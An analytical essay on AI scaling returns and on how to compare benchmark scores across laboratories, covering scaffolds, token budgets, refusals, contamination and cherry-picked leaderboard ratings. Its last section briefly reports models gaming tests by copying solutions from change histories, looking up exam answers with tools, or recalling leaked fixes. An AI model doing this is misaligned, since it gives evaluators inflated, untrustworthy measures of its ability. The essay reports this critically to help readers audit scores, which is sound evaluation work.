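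| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models and scored ten points more than GPT-4o, so stronger pretraining was still improving scores. But o1 scored more than 15 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and o3 scored 22 points above it. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The score rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no change in loss. Some of the reasoning models' advantage comes from writing many more tokens per answer, which customers pay for. Even so, a laboratory with a fixed budget in early 2025 would have been right to spend its next dollar on reinforcement learning.

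The sceptics were therefore right that pretraining alone would not repeat the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, at least at OpenAI and until late 2025. Newport's second claim, that post-training could not make up the difference, now looks wrong. By Mowshowitz's reading of the curve, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI scores it 21 points higher than GPT-4.5.

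Pretraining also began to improve again. Mowshowitz dates the change to GPT-5.3 and sees a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss during 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automated research. It also reports that OpenAI's attempts at open mathematical problems began to produce groundbreaking results after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. If the lower loss led to those results, small reductions in loss can still bring large new abilities, contrary to what the sceptics expected.

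The curve has weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI changed the way its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz warns that the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. More importantly for judging returns to compute, OpenAI plotted the loss against time. Raschka, who takes the curve as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, would still like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the loss fell in 2026 because the company used compute more efficiently or because it used much more of it.

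### Do cheap models catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues accept the scaling law. They argue that if each further tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the last, a laboratory that keeps multiplying its spending must eventually gain very little over one that does not. Models trained on small budgets, which they call "meek", would end up nearly as good as the best.

In the argument, two developers each start with $1,000 per training run. The first never spends more, while the second multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. Each year, cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. The first developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year, and the second's grows about fourteenfold.

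With the constants given earlier, the difference in loss is 0.12 after one year and peaks at about 0.20 after three years and four months. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years, even though the large developer is spending about $340 million per training run and the small one still spends $1,000. The timing of the peak depends on how steeply loss falls with compute. With the flatter curve from the 2020 scaling study, the peak comes after about ten years.

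The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best overall score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the best score among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap narrowed markedly, though some of the narrowing may only reflect the test's ceiling. When they grouped models by number of parameters instead of price, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they call the data inconclusive.

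The claim depends on whether differences in loss are the right measure of an advantage. In Ho and colleagues' equation, capability rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. A leader whose compute grows fourfold a year would then extend its lead over a rival with constant compute by about five ECI points a year for as long as the growth lasted, even if their models' losses converged.

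Google DeepMind has released several open Gemma models of nearly the same size, which allows a rough test. Epoch AI scored them as follows.

| Model | Parameters | Release date | ECI | Best score of any model at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | June 2024 | 122.4 | 130.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | March 2025 | 130.8 | 142.7 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | April 2026 | 142.4 | 158.6 | 16.2 |

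Gemma improved quickly, gaining 20 points on the ECI in 21 months at almost constant size, but its gap to the best model more than doubled, growing by nearly five points a year. That growth is close to what the logarithmic equation predicts, although three models are weak evidence and Google may have trained the later ones on more text.

The paper also assumes that everyone benefits from new algorithms at the same time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Chinese laboratories save effort by, for example, training on the outputs of American models or adopting techniques that American laboratories have already shown to work. On that estimate, using the leader's work cuts the followers'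 lag by about half, and a developer in isolation could not do this.

ChinaTalk instead takes the logarithmic relationship to mean that a laboratory could give up a large share of its compute and lose less ground than one might expect. At nine points per tenfold increase, halving the compute for a training run would lower the score by about 2.7 points, or ten weeks of progress at the recent pace. Small differences in compute therefore matter little, but a thousandfold difference still matters.

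Gundlach and colleagues themselves have doubts about applying the argument to current models. They attribute convergence to the limited number of skills needed to predict human text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can teach skills that human text does not contain, and the researchers leave open whether models would still converge in that case. This exception is large, because reinforcement learning produced the jump from GPT-4o to o1.

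### What a fixed training budget can buy

Scaling laws describe averages under controlled conditions, but a company planning a model wants to know how good it could be after competent post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 5,000 existing test results and 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute, a curve they call the capability boundary. The curve isn't set by the very best result, which might be a fluke, or by the many models that were post-trained badly.

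S-shaped curves in the logarithm of pretraining compute fit the boundaries well. With 10²⁴ operations, a developer could expect about 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions precisely.

The researchers then tested whether the boundaries changed over time. They divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curves to one period and checked how many models in the next one exceeded them. If the boundaries had not moved, about 2% of the newer models should have exceeded them. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science test GPQA, the share was within two percentage points of that. It was higher on IFEval and higher still on MATH. The boundary in mathematics kept rising, so the same pretraining compute produced a better score in each period.

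A comparison with models that had not yet undergone post-training suggests why. These models already came close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but were far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Post-training adds little knowledge but greatly improves reasoning, so improvements in post-training shifted the boundary on the tasks where models had the most to gain. A developer who wants a higher score on a knowledge test therefore mostly needs more pretraining compute, but may need only a better method to raise a mathematics score.

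Stable boundaries on four benchmarks are mostly compatible with a sixfold yearly gain from software, because most of the periods lasted only three months. Sixfold a year is less than 1.6-fold a quarter, which would raise the expected score only slightly on a flattening curve. But the result suggests that the sixfold figure averages very different rates, fast in mathematics and slow in factual knowledge. The models in the main comparison also have openly available weights, and their developers may not have used the laboratories' best methods.

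Reasoning ability also grows with model size, though less than proportionally. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) gave simple problems of adjustable length to five related DeepSeek models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to add up a list of numbers. The length of list a model could typically handle grew from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest, increasing by a factor of 1.6 with each doubling of parameters. The authors describe this as diminishing returns because doubling the size less than doubled the ability. Yet the gain per doubling was far larger than in the scaling law for loss, and it stayed proportionally the same as the models grew. The larger models did not use noticeably fewer tokens to solve problems of a given length.

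### Better models from smaller training runs

Kaplan also disclosed in his reply to Pachocki that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) quotes the statement that many of the models used "considerably less" and adds that the figure includes post-training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms.

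The figures above rely on estimates of training compute, because laboratories usually keep the actual amounts secret. If these estimates are too high for recent models, a fit like that of Ho and colleagues will attribute to compute some gains that came from software, and the true software gain will be more than sixfold a year. Even at sixfold, a run of 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2026 would achieve what a run of 3.6 × 10²⁷ would have achieved two years earlier.

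Size may still matter at Anthropic. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The Fable models set Anthropic's ECI records in June and November. If Nesov is right, Anthropic's best scores still came from its largest training runs, and better algorithms allowed the smaller models to follow closely behind.

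The size of the final training run also leaves out much of the compute that goes into a better model, because researchers use compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Suppose a laboratory uses one unit of compute to train its flagship in each of two years, but increases its experiments from two units to eight. The second flagship is better although its training run is no larger, so the return on training compute looks infinite, but the laboratory has tripled its total compute from three units to nine. McCandlish makes the underlying point that compute remains an important foundation of AI research even though training runs have grown less than outsiders assumed.

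Outsiders cannot easily judge whether research on this scale has begun to yield less. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic for a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis from the published version, so readers cannot check the part that bears most directly on returns.

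*From AGI to ASI* estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, while the compute each dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates are close to the fourfold annual growth in the largest training runs. Laboratories use some of this hardware to serve customers rather than to train models or run experiments, so spending on it gives only a rough idea of what progress costs.

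Still, it shows how progress can stay steady while returns on money diminish sharply. A laboratory might spend $1 billion on compute in the first year, $2.5 billion in the second and $6.25 billion in the third, and gain 14 ECI points each year. Each point would cost about $71 million in the first year and $446 million, about six times as much, in the third. A forecaster would see no slowdown in the laboratory's results, but its investors would need revenue to grow about as fast as the cost per point for the spending to remain worthwhile.

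## Checking that two laboratories' scores were obtained in the same way

The cost of a gain matters only if the gain is real, and part of the gap between two published scores can come from how each laboratory ran the test. ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently models work out the rules of games they have never seen, is an extreme case. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

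The published scores for Astra and Sol were obtained with different scaffolds. A scaffold, which laboratories often call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and lets it take many steps. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the "Standard" scaffold, which works the same way for every provider and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard scaffold. Astra therefore beat Sol by 55 points when both used the standard scaffold, and the other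 37 points of the published gap came from the change of scaffold.

The choice of scaffold even changes which flagship scores higher. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Claude Fable 5.2's scores as 79% with the standard scaffold and 97.7% with the provider's. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 16 points with the standard scaffold and trails it by a point or two with the provider's. ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things and labels each result with the scaffold used. A researcher who wants to isolate the model needs the standard score, while a customer who will use the provider's software may care more about the other.

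### Conditions that change a score

A token budget lowers a score by ending attempts early. If a model needs 2 million tokens to solve a problem and the test stops at 1 million, the tester records a failure, just as for a problem the model could never solve. Limits on time or the number of steps have the same effect, so two tests can have very different budgets even if neither states a token limit.

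A model's reasoning effort setting can change its score by a few points. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 scored 62 at high effort and 65 at maximum on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. But effort can matter much less than the scaffold. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard scaffold.

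Tools such as web search and code execution let a model look up or calculate answers instead of relying only on its training. A comparison table by R&D World (2026) shows the effect on Humanity's Last Exam scores.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
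| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |

Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 8.4 points when neither model has tools and by 5.7 when both do, but comparing Opus 4.8 without tools to GPT-5.5 with them would put GPT-5.5 ahead by 2.4. Tools also shrink the apparent improvement between generations. Mythos 5 scored 2.2 points higher than Mythos Preview when neither had tools, but no higher when both did.

Scaffolds also affect more ordinary benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether models can complete programming tasks by typing commands into a computer, each laboratory's figures put its own model first. In R&D World's table, Mythos 5 scores 88.0% and GPT-5.5 scores 83.4%. But R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), a chart based on figures OpenAI reported for a later launch, puts GPT-5.5 at 88.0% and Mythos 5 at 84.3%. The chart also shows Anthropic's own results, which are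 3.7 points higher than OpenAI's for Mythos 5 and 3.8 points higher for Opus 4.8.

One benchmark name may cover several sets of tasks. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the programming benchmark's Diamond set, 34.3% on its Main set and 51.8% on its Extended set. The scoring rule can change a result just as much. Mowshowitz reports that on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, Fable 5.2 scored 89% with partial credit for unfinished tasks and 55% without it.

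Scores for Anthropic's recent flagships can also depend on how testers handle refusals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When Fable refuses a question, a tester can pass the question to another model or count it as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes how Artificial Analysis, when testing Fable 5, let the older Opus 4.8 answer about 8% of the tasks in its index, so the published result blended two models.

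Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when other Claude models could answer in its place, and 79.0% when Vals AI counted those tasks as failures. The substitutes answered on 23 of the 267 tasks, and the six-point difference implies that 16 of the 23 succeeded. The higher score is more relevant to customers who receive the same substitute answers, and the lower one to anyone studying Fable 5.1 itself.

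### Several attempts at the same task

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of failing once is 1 − p, and the probability of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails five times is 0.7⁵, or 0.168, so it has an 83.2% chance of succeeding at least once. If one laboratory allowed five attempts and another allowed one, two equally good models could score 83% and 30%.

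Repeating a test and averaging the results makes the score steadier but does not raise it. Terminal-Bench's team ran each model three times on each of the 70 tasks in its science benchmark and reported the share of all runs that succeeded.

The formula overstates how much real attempts help because tasks differ in difficulty. A model scores 30% with a single attempt on each of the following three invented benchmarks.

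| Chance of success on each task | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 30% | 83.2% |
| 60% on half of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 30% | 49.5% |
| 100% on three-tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 30% | 30% |

Extra attempts don't raise the score on tasks the model always solves or never solves. 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ rises more slowly as p grows, so its average over tasks of unequal difficulty is always lower than its value at the average p. Attempts within one conversation are even less independent, because the model may repeat a mistaken idea from its previous answer.

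In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, Jessica McFadyen and four colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compared one long attempt at a task with ten separate attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. They counted the task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, the average score rose only from 67.3% to 70.1%. The formula, which treats attempts as independent, would have predicted 97% even if the smaller budget had cut the chance of success to 30% per attempt. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was larger, from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

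Feedback between attempts makes each new attempt more useful, because the model can rule out answers that failed. In the extreme case of a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that is told when it is wrong and never repeats a guess will find the answer within four attempts, even if it knows nothing about the subject. Programmers with automatic tests can give a model accurate feedback of this kind, but a lawyer asking for a legal opinion usually can't.

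### How much larger budgets and second chances add

In their main experiment, published in June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues held the scaffold constant and varied the budget and the feedback. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They used SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Humanity's Last Exam without its multiple-choice questions, and the hard version of HealthBench, in which a grader compares medical answers with criteria written by doctors.

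All six models used high reasoning effort, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call from the scaffold. When the text of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended if another model judged three submissions in a row equivalent.

In one condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and it stopped after a fully correct answer. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition, for a total of nearly 24,000 attempts.

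The table compares performance at the budget published tests usually allow with performance at the largest budget in the study. Where the usual budget is a range, the table uses its upper end. The gains are averages over all six models and both feedback conditions. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
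|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (hard) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench looks small mainly because the token budget grew by little more than a third. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit, so a much larger budget might have raised their scores considerably. On HealthBench, the budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect on scores, so a larger budget probably wouldn't explain a rival's better score there, at least with this scaffold.

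Resubmission helped on every benchmark. The next table gives the increase from a model's first answer to the best result it reached.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| HealthBench (hard) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 |

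Feedback had a statistically significant effect only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The effect was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where models with feedback ended up with about twice the score of their first answers.

The gains from resubmitting answers overlap with the gains from larger token budgets, because every new submission uses tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission can still help a lot while a larger budget adds very little. Models made nine-tenths of their improvement within three or four submissions, and more than nine in ten unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept giving the same answer, before it ran out of tokens. The two tables also use different scales for HealthBench, because the resubmission gains are based on whether an answer passed a cut-off of 0.38 out of 1.

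### Why a small budget can hide a better model

McFadyen and colleagues also asked what had improved between generations. They define a model's *reach* as the share of tasks it solves in at least two attempts, so that a single lucky success does not count. *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens the model needs for the tasks within its reach, and *reliability* is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed.

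Reach grew on all five benchmarks, most on FrontierMath. Reliability grew on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens, and this could have hidden an improvement in efficiency. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on tasks every model could solve, and found broadly the same pattern.

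A test with a small token budget can hide a new model's progress on harder tasks. Suppose an old model solves 40 tasks out of 100, none of which takes more than 300,000 tokens. Its successor solves the same 40 with just as few tokens, plus 25 harder ones that take about 3 million tokens each. Both models score 40% with a limit of 1 million tokens per task, but the successor scores 65% if the limit is 10 million. The FrontierMath results resemble this example. As the budget grew, the scores of Opus 4 and GPT-5, the oldest models in the study, levelled off early, while those of later models generally continued to improve.

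Limits on tokens and submissions can also distort the comparison. If a new model needs 800,000 tokens for a task and the old one needs 1.2 million, only the new model gets credit under a limit of 1 million, even though both can solve the task. Allowing many submissions can shrink the gap, because newer models more often got the answer right the first time on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, and so gained less from further tries. The researchers recommend testing successive generations at the same wide range of budgets, which would reveal all of these effects.

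The direction of the study's effects is much more certain than their size. With 12 FrontierMath tasks, each task is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points amounts to about one and a half tasks per model. The margins of error on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are almost as wide as the gains, and newer models may have seen some of the FrontierMath problems in training. Because the study used a sample of tasks and unusually large budgets, its scores should not be compared with published ones. It also tested only one scaffold, and its newest model dates from March 2026, with several flagship models released since.

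For buyers, the rule for counting successes is a bigger problem. The study counted an attempt as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models sometimes found a good answer and then made it worse. A customer who receives a dozen answers and cannot tell which is correct will not get the performance the study measured.

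### Reading the launch table for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI states on its launch page for Astra that the model's scores are "the maximum at any effort", so different rows of the table may describe the model at different effort settings. Artificial Analysis lists Astra's default effort as medium, so customers who never change the setting may get worse results than the table shows.

Taking the maximum also favors scores that are high by chance. If a model were equally good under five settings and the measured scores had independent errors, each with a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

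The following rows show how much the conditions differ within a single launch table. "Best Claude score" means the best that OpenAI lists.

| Row | Astra | Best Claude score | Known conditions | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 30.2% (Opus 5) | Astra used OpenAI's own scaffold | No |
| BenchCAD | 95.9% | 84.3% (Fable 5.1) | Claude models took a version with three modifications | No |
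| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Fable 5) | Astra received extra instructions about writing clean code | Only roughly |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2% | 65.0% (Fable 5.1) | Tools allowed, but not specified | Unclear |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 92.7% | 87.3% (Fable 5) | No tools; the Claude score is from Mythos | Mostly |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 70.2% (Opus 5) | Same offline subset and partial credit; the Claude score uses official settings | Yes |
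| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 60.9% (Fable 5) | OpenAI tested the Claude models itself, with one grader | Yes, with care |
| Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 (Fable 5.1) | An outside firm's index, with the same version for every model | Yes |

Rows with unequal test conditions can still be informative if the likely direction of the bias is known. OpenAI describes the extra FrontierCode instructions as similar to those in its programming product and not optimised for the benchmark. They tell the model to follow a project's conventions and avoid unnecessary files, which probably helped Astra. Astra still scored slightly below Fable 5, so the row does not support the claim that Astra writes better code.

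ScreenSpot-Pro measures whether a model can find things on a screen. Fable's safeguards against hacking and biological misuse should rarely matter there, so Mythos is a reasonable stand-in for Fable. The HealthBench Professional row needs more caution because OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader, and because Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5.1 refused. However, OpenAI disclosed both choices and followed the same procedure for all the Claude models.

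BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, has no explanatory note. Astra scores 91.5% and Opus 5 scores 90.8%. In R&D World's table, having several copies of a model work together instead of one alone raises Mythos 5's score from 88.0% to 93.3% and Opus 4.8's from 84.3% to 88.5%. Astra's 0.7-point lead over Opus 5 is smaller than either increase, so it means little unless the reader knows whether each laboratory used one copy or several.

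Other sources can sometimes supply what the footnotes leave out. The Terminal-Bench-Science row gives 30.0% for Opus 5, 22.4% for Sol and 21.4% for Fable 5, and these scores match the benchmark's official results page. In those tests, the Claude models used Anthropic's Claude Code as a scaffold and Sol used OpenAI's Codex. But OpenAI's figures for the two leaders, 64.6% for Astra and 52.6% for Fable 5.1, cannot come from three complete runs of all 70 tasks. Three runs would give 210 outcomes, of which 135 successes would be 64.3% and 136 would be 64.8%. No whole number of successes would give 52.6% either.

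The leaderboard on the website of Snorkel AI, a data company, lists 68.1% for Astra and 40.0% for Fable 5.1, and both scores are consistent with 210 outcomes. Astra leads by 28 points there and by 12 in OpenAI's table. Fable 5.1's score differs by 12.6 points between the two sources, which random variation between runs does not easily explain, since its standard error with 210 outcomes is at most 3.5 points. Astra is ahead in both places, but any figure for its lead should come with its source. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the comparison at Anthropic's November launch put Astra at 68.1%, higher than the score OpenAI had published for its own model.

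Rival laboratories' scores agree more closely on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. Vellum, a software company that summarised Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.1, gives 31.4% for that model and 26.9% for Opus 5, the same as OpenAI's table. The two sources differ by 1.5 points or less on Sol and Fable 5. Astra's lead, at 41.4%, is too large for differences of this size to explain. Anthropic had given Fable 5 a zero wherever its safeguards intervened, so some of the rise from 17.1% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1 may reflect fewer interventions.

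A newer model can appear worse than its predecessor when the two were scored on different versions of an index. On version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and Astra 61.2. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the newer Fable model a score of 65, but the firm has evidently changed the index since September, because its current score for Astra is 57. The best Fable model's lead over Astra grew from 4.5 points to 8. The page's label, "Max, Default Fallback", also states the effort setting and how the firm handled refusals, which few launch tables do.

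### A checklist for comparing two scores

- Check that the benchmark's name, version, task subset and scoring rule all match.
- Find the token, time or step limit, and ask whether scores were still rising when models reached it.
- Compare models at the effort setting you would use, and beware of "maximum at any effort".
- Match the tools and scaffold, or use results from an outside tester who ran both models.
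- Find out whether the score is an average over runs or counts the best of several attempts, and whether the model received feedback.
- See who answered when the model refused, and whether the tested version is the one on sale.
- If a condition is missing, look for the same model's score elsewhere. When two sources disagree by more than the gap between the rivals, treat the ranking as unsettled.

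## Checking scores for leaked answers, selective reporting and ceilings

Laboratories can run a test the same way and still publish misleading scores. The model may have seen the answers during training, or the laboratory may have tested many versions and published only the best result. The answer key may contain mistakes, or the test may have too few questions to separate two good models. Some of these faults exaggerate the gain from a new flagship model, while others hide it.

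### Leaked answers and practice for the test

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. Laboratories gather much of that data from the public internet, so published test questions can end up in it by accident. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new problems of the same kind.

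SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed to leaked answers. Its 500 tasks come from bugs that the developers of 12 open-source projects had already fixed, so the bug reports and repairs were public before the test existed. OpenAI had experts screen the tasks in 2024, but stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for leaks in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task, using up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the description and the repair when given only a task's identification number.

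Memory also helped a model pass tests it should have failed. In one task, the tests require a parameter that the description never mentions. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter, and added it. OpenAI counted 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although they should have been almost impossible. These account for 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the size of the problem, because a model could have solved some of the 31 by guessing.

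Testing the model on unpublished questions gives a better estimate. Suppose an older model, trained before a benchmark appeared, scores 60% on the public questions and 57% on a private set. The private set is then about three points harder. If a newer model scores 80% and 72%, about three points of its eight-point gap come from difficulty, and the other five suggest contamination. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for this purpose, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the benchmark's paper in Nature. However, outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes.

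Answers can also leak during the test if the model has tools. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam of that name, had another model search the transcripts for looked-up answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Artificial Analysis found a similar problem on SWE-Bench Pro, where some models copied the solution from the project's change history. The firm removed the test from its coding index in June 2026, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

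A laboratory can raise a score without any leak by training on material that resembles the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. They trained versions of one model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. New private questions of the same type would not have exposed this, because the model had become better at answering that type. A reader would have to look at a different benchmark for the same skill.

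Contamination usually makes the return on a new model look larger than it is, because newer models' training data includes more of the discussion that has built up around a test. Kaliaperumal estimates that the odds of solving a SWE-bench Verified task multiply by about 5.8 each year, but the estimate uses scores up to July 2026, so it may count some memorisation as progress. When laboratories move to a new benchmark, the memorised part of the score disappears, and a model that has improved can look as if it has stalled.

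### The best of many tries

Chatbot Arena rates models using its visitors' votes. Singh and colleagues found that some companies could privately test several unreleased versions and publish only one version's rating. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. Google tested ten between January and March. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

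Every rating contains some random error, because it depends on who happened to vote and on what. Publishing the highest of several such ratings favours versions whose errors happened to raise their ratings, so the published rating is too high on average. OpenAI's "maximum at any effort" has the same problem.

To measure the effect, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy received a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models or versions in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11 if the site used the usual 95% intervals. With errors of that size, the higher rating of two identical copies would be about 6 points too high on average, the highest of ten about 16, and the highest of 27 about 21.

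The paper's simulations give larger but inconsistent effects. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. The simulated versions also differed in quality, so part of the gain came from finding a better model. That part does not distort the score if the company sells the version it tested, but Singh and colleagues found that the site did not guarantee this. The experiment with identical copies is stronger evidence because it does not depend on any assumption about quality. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

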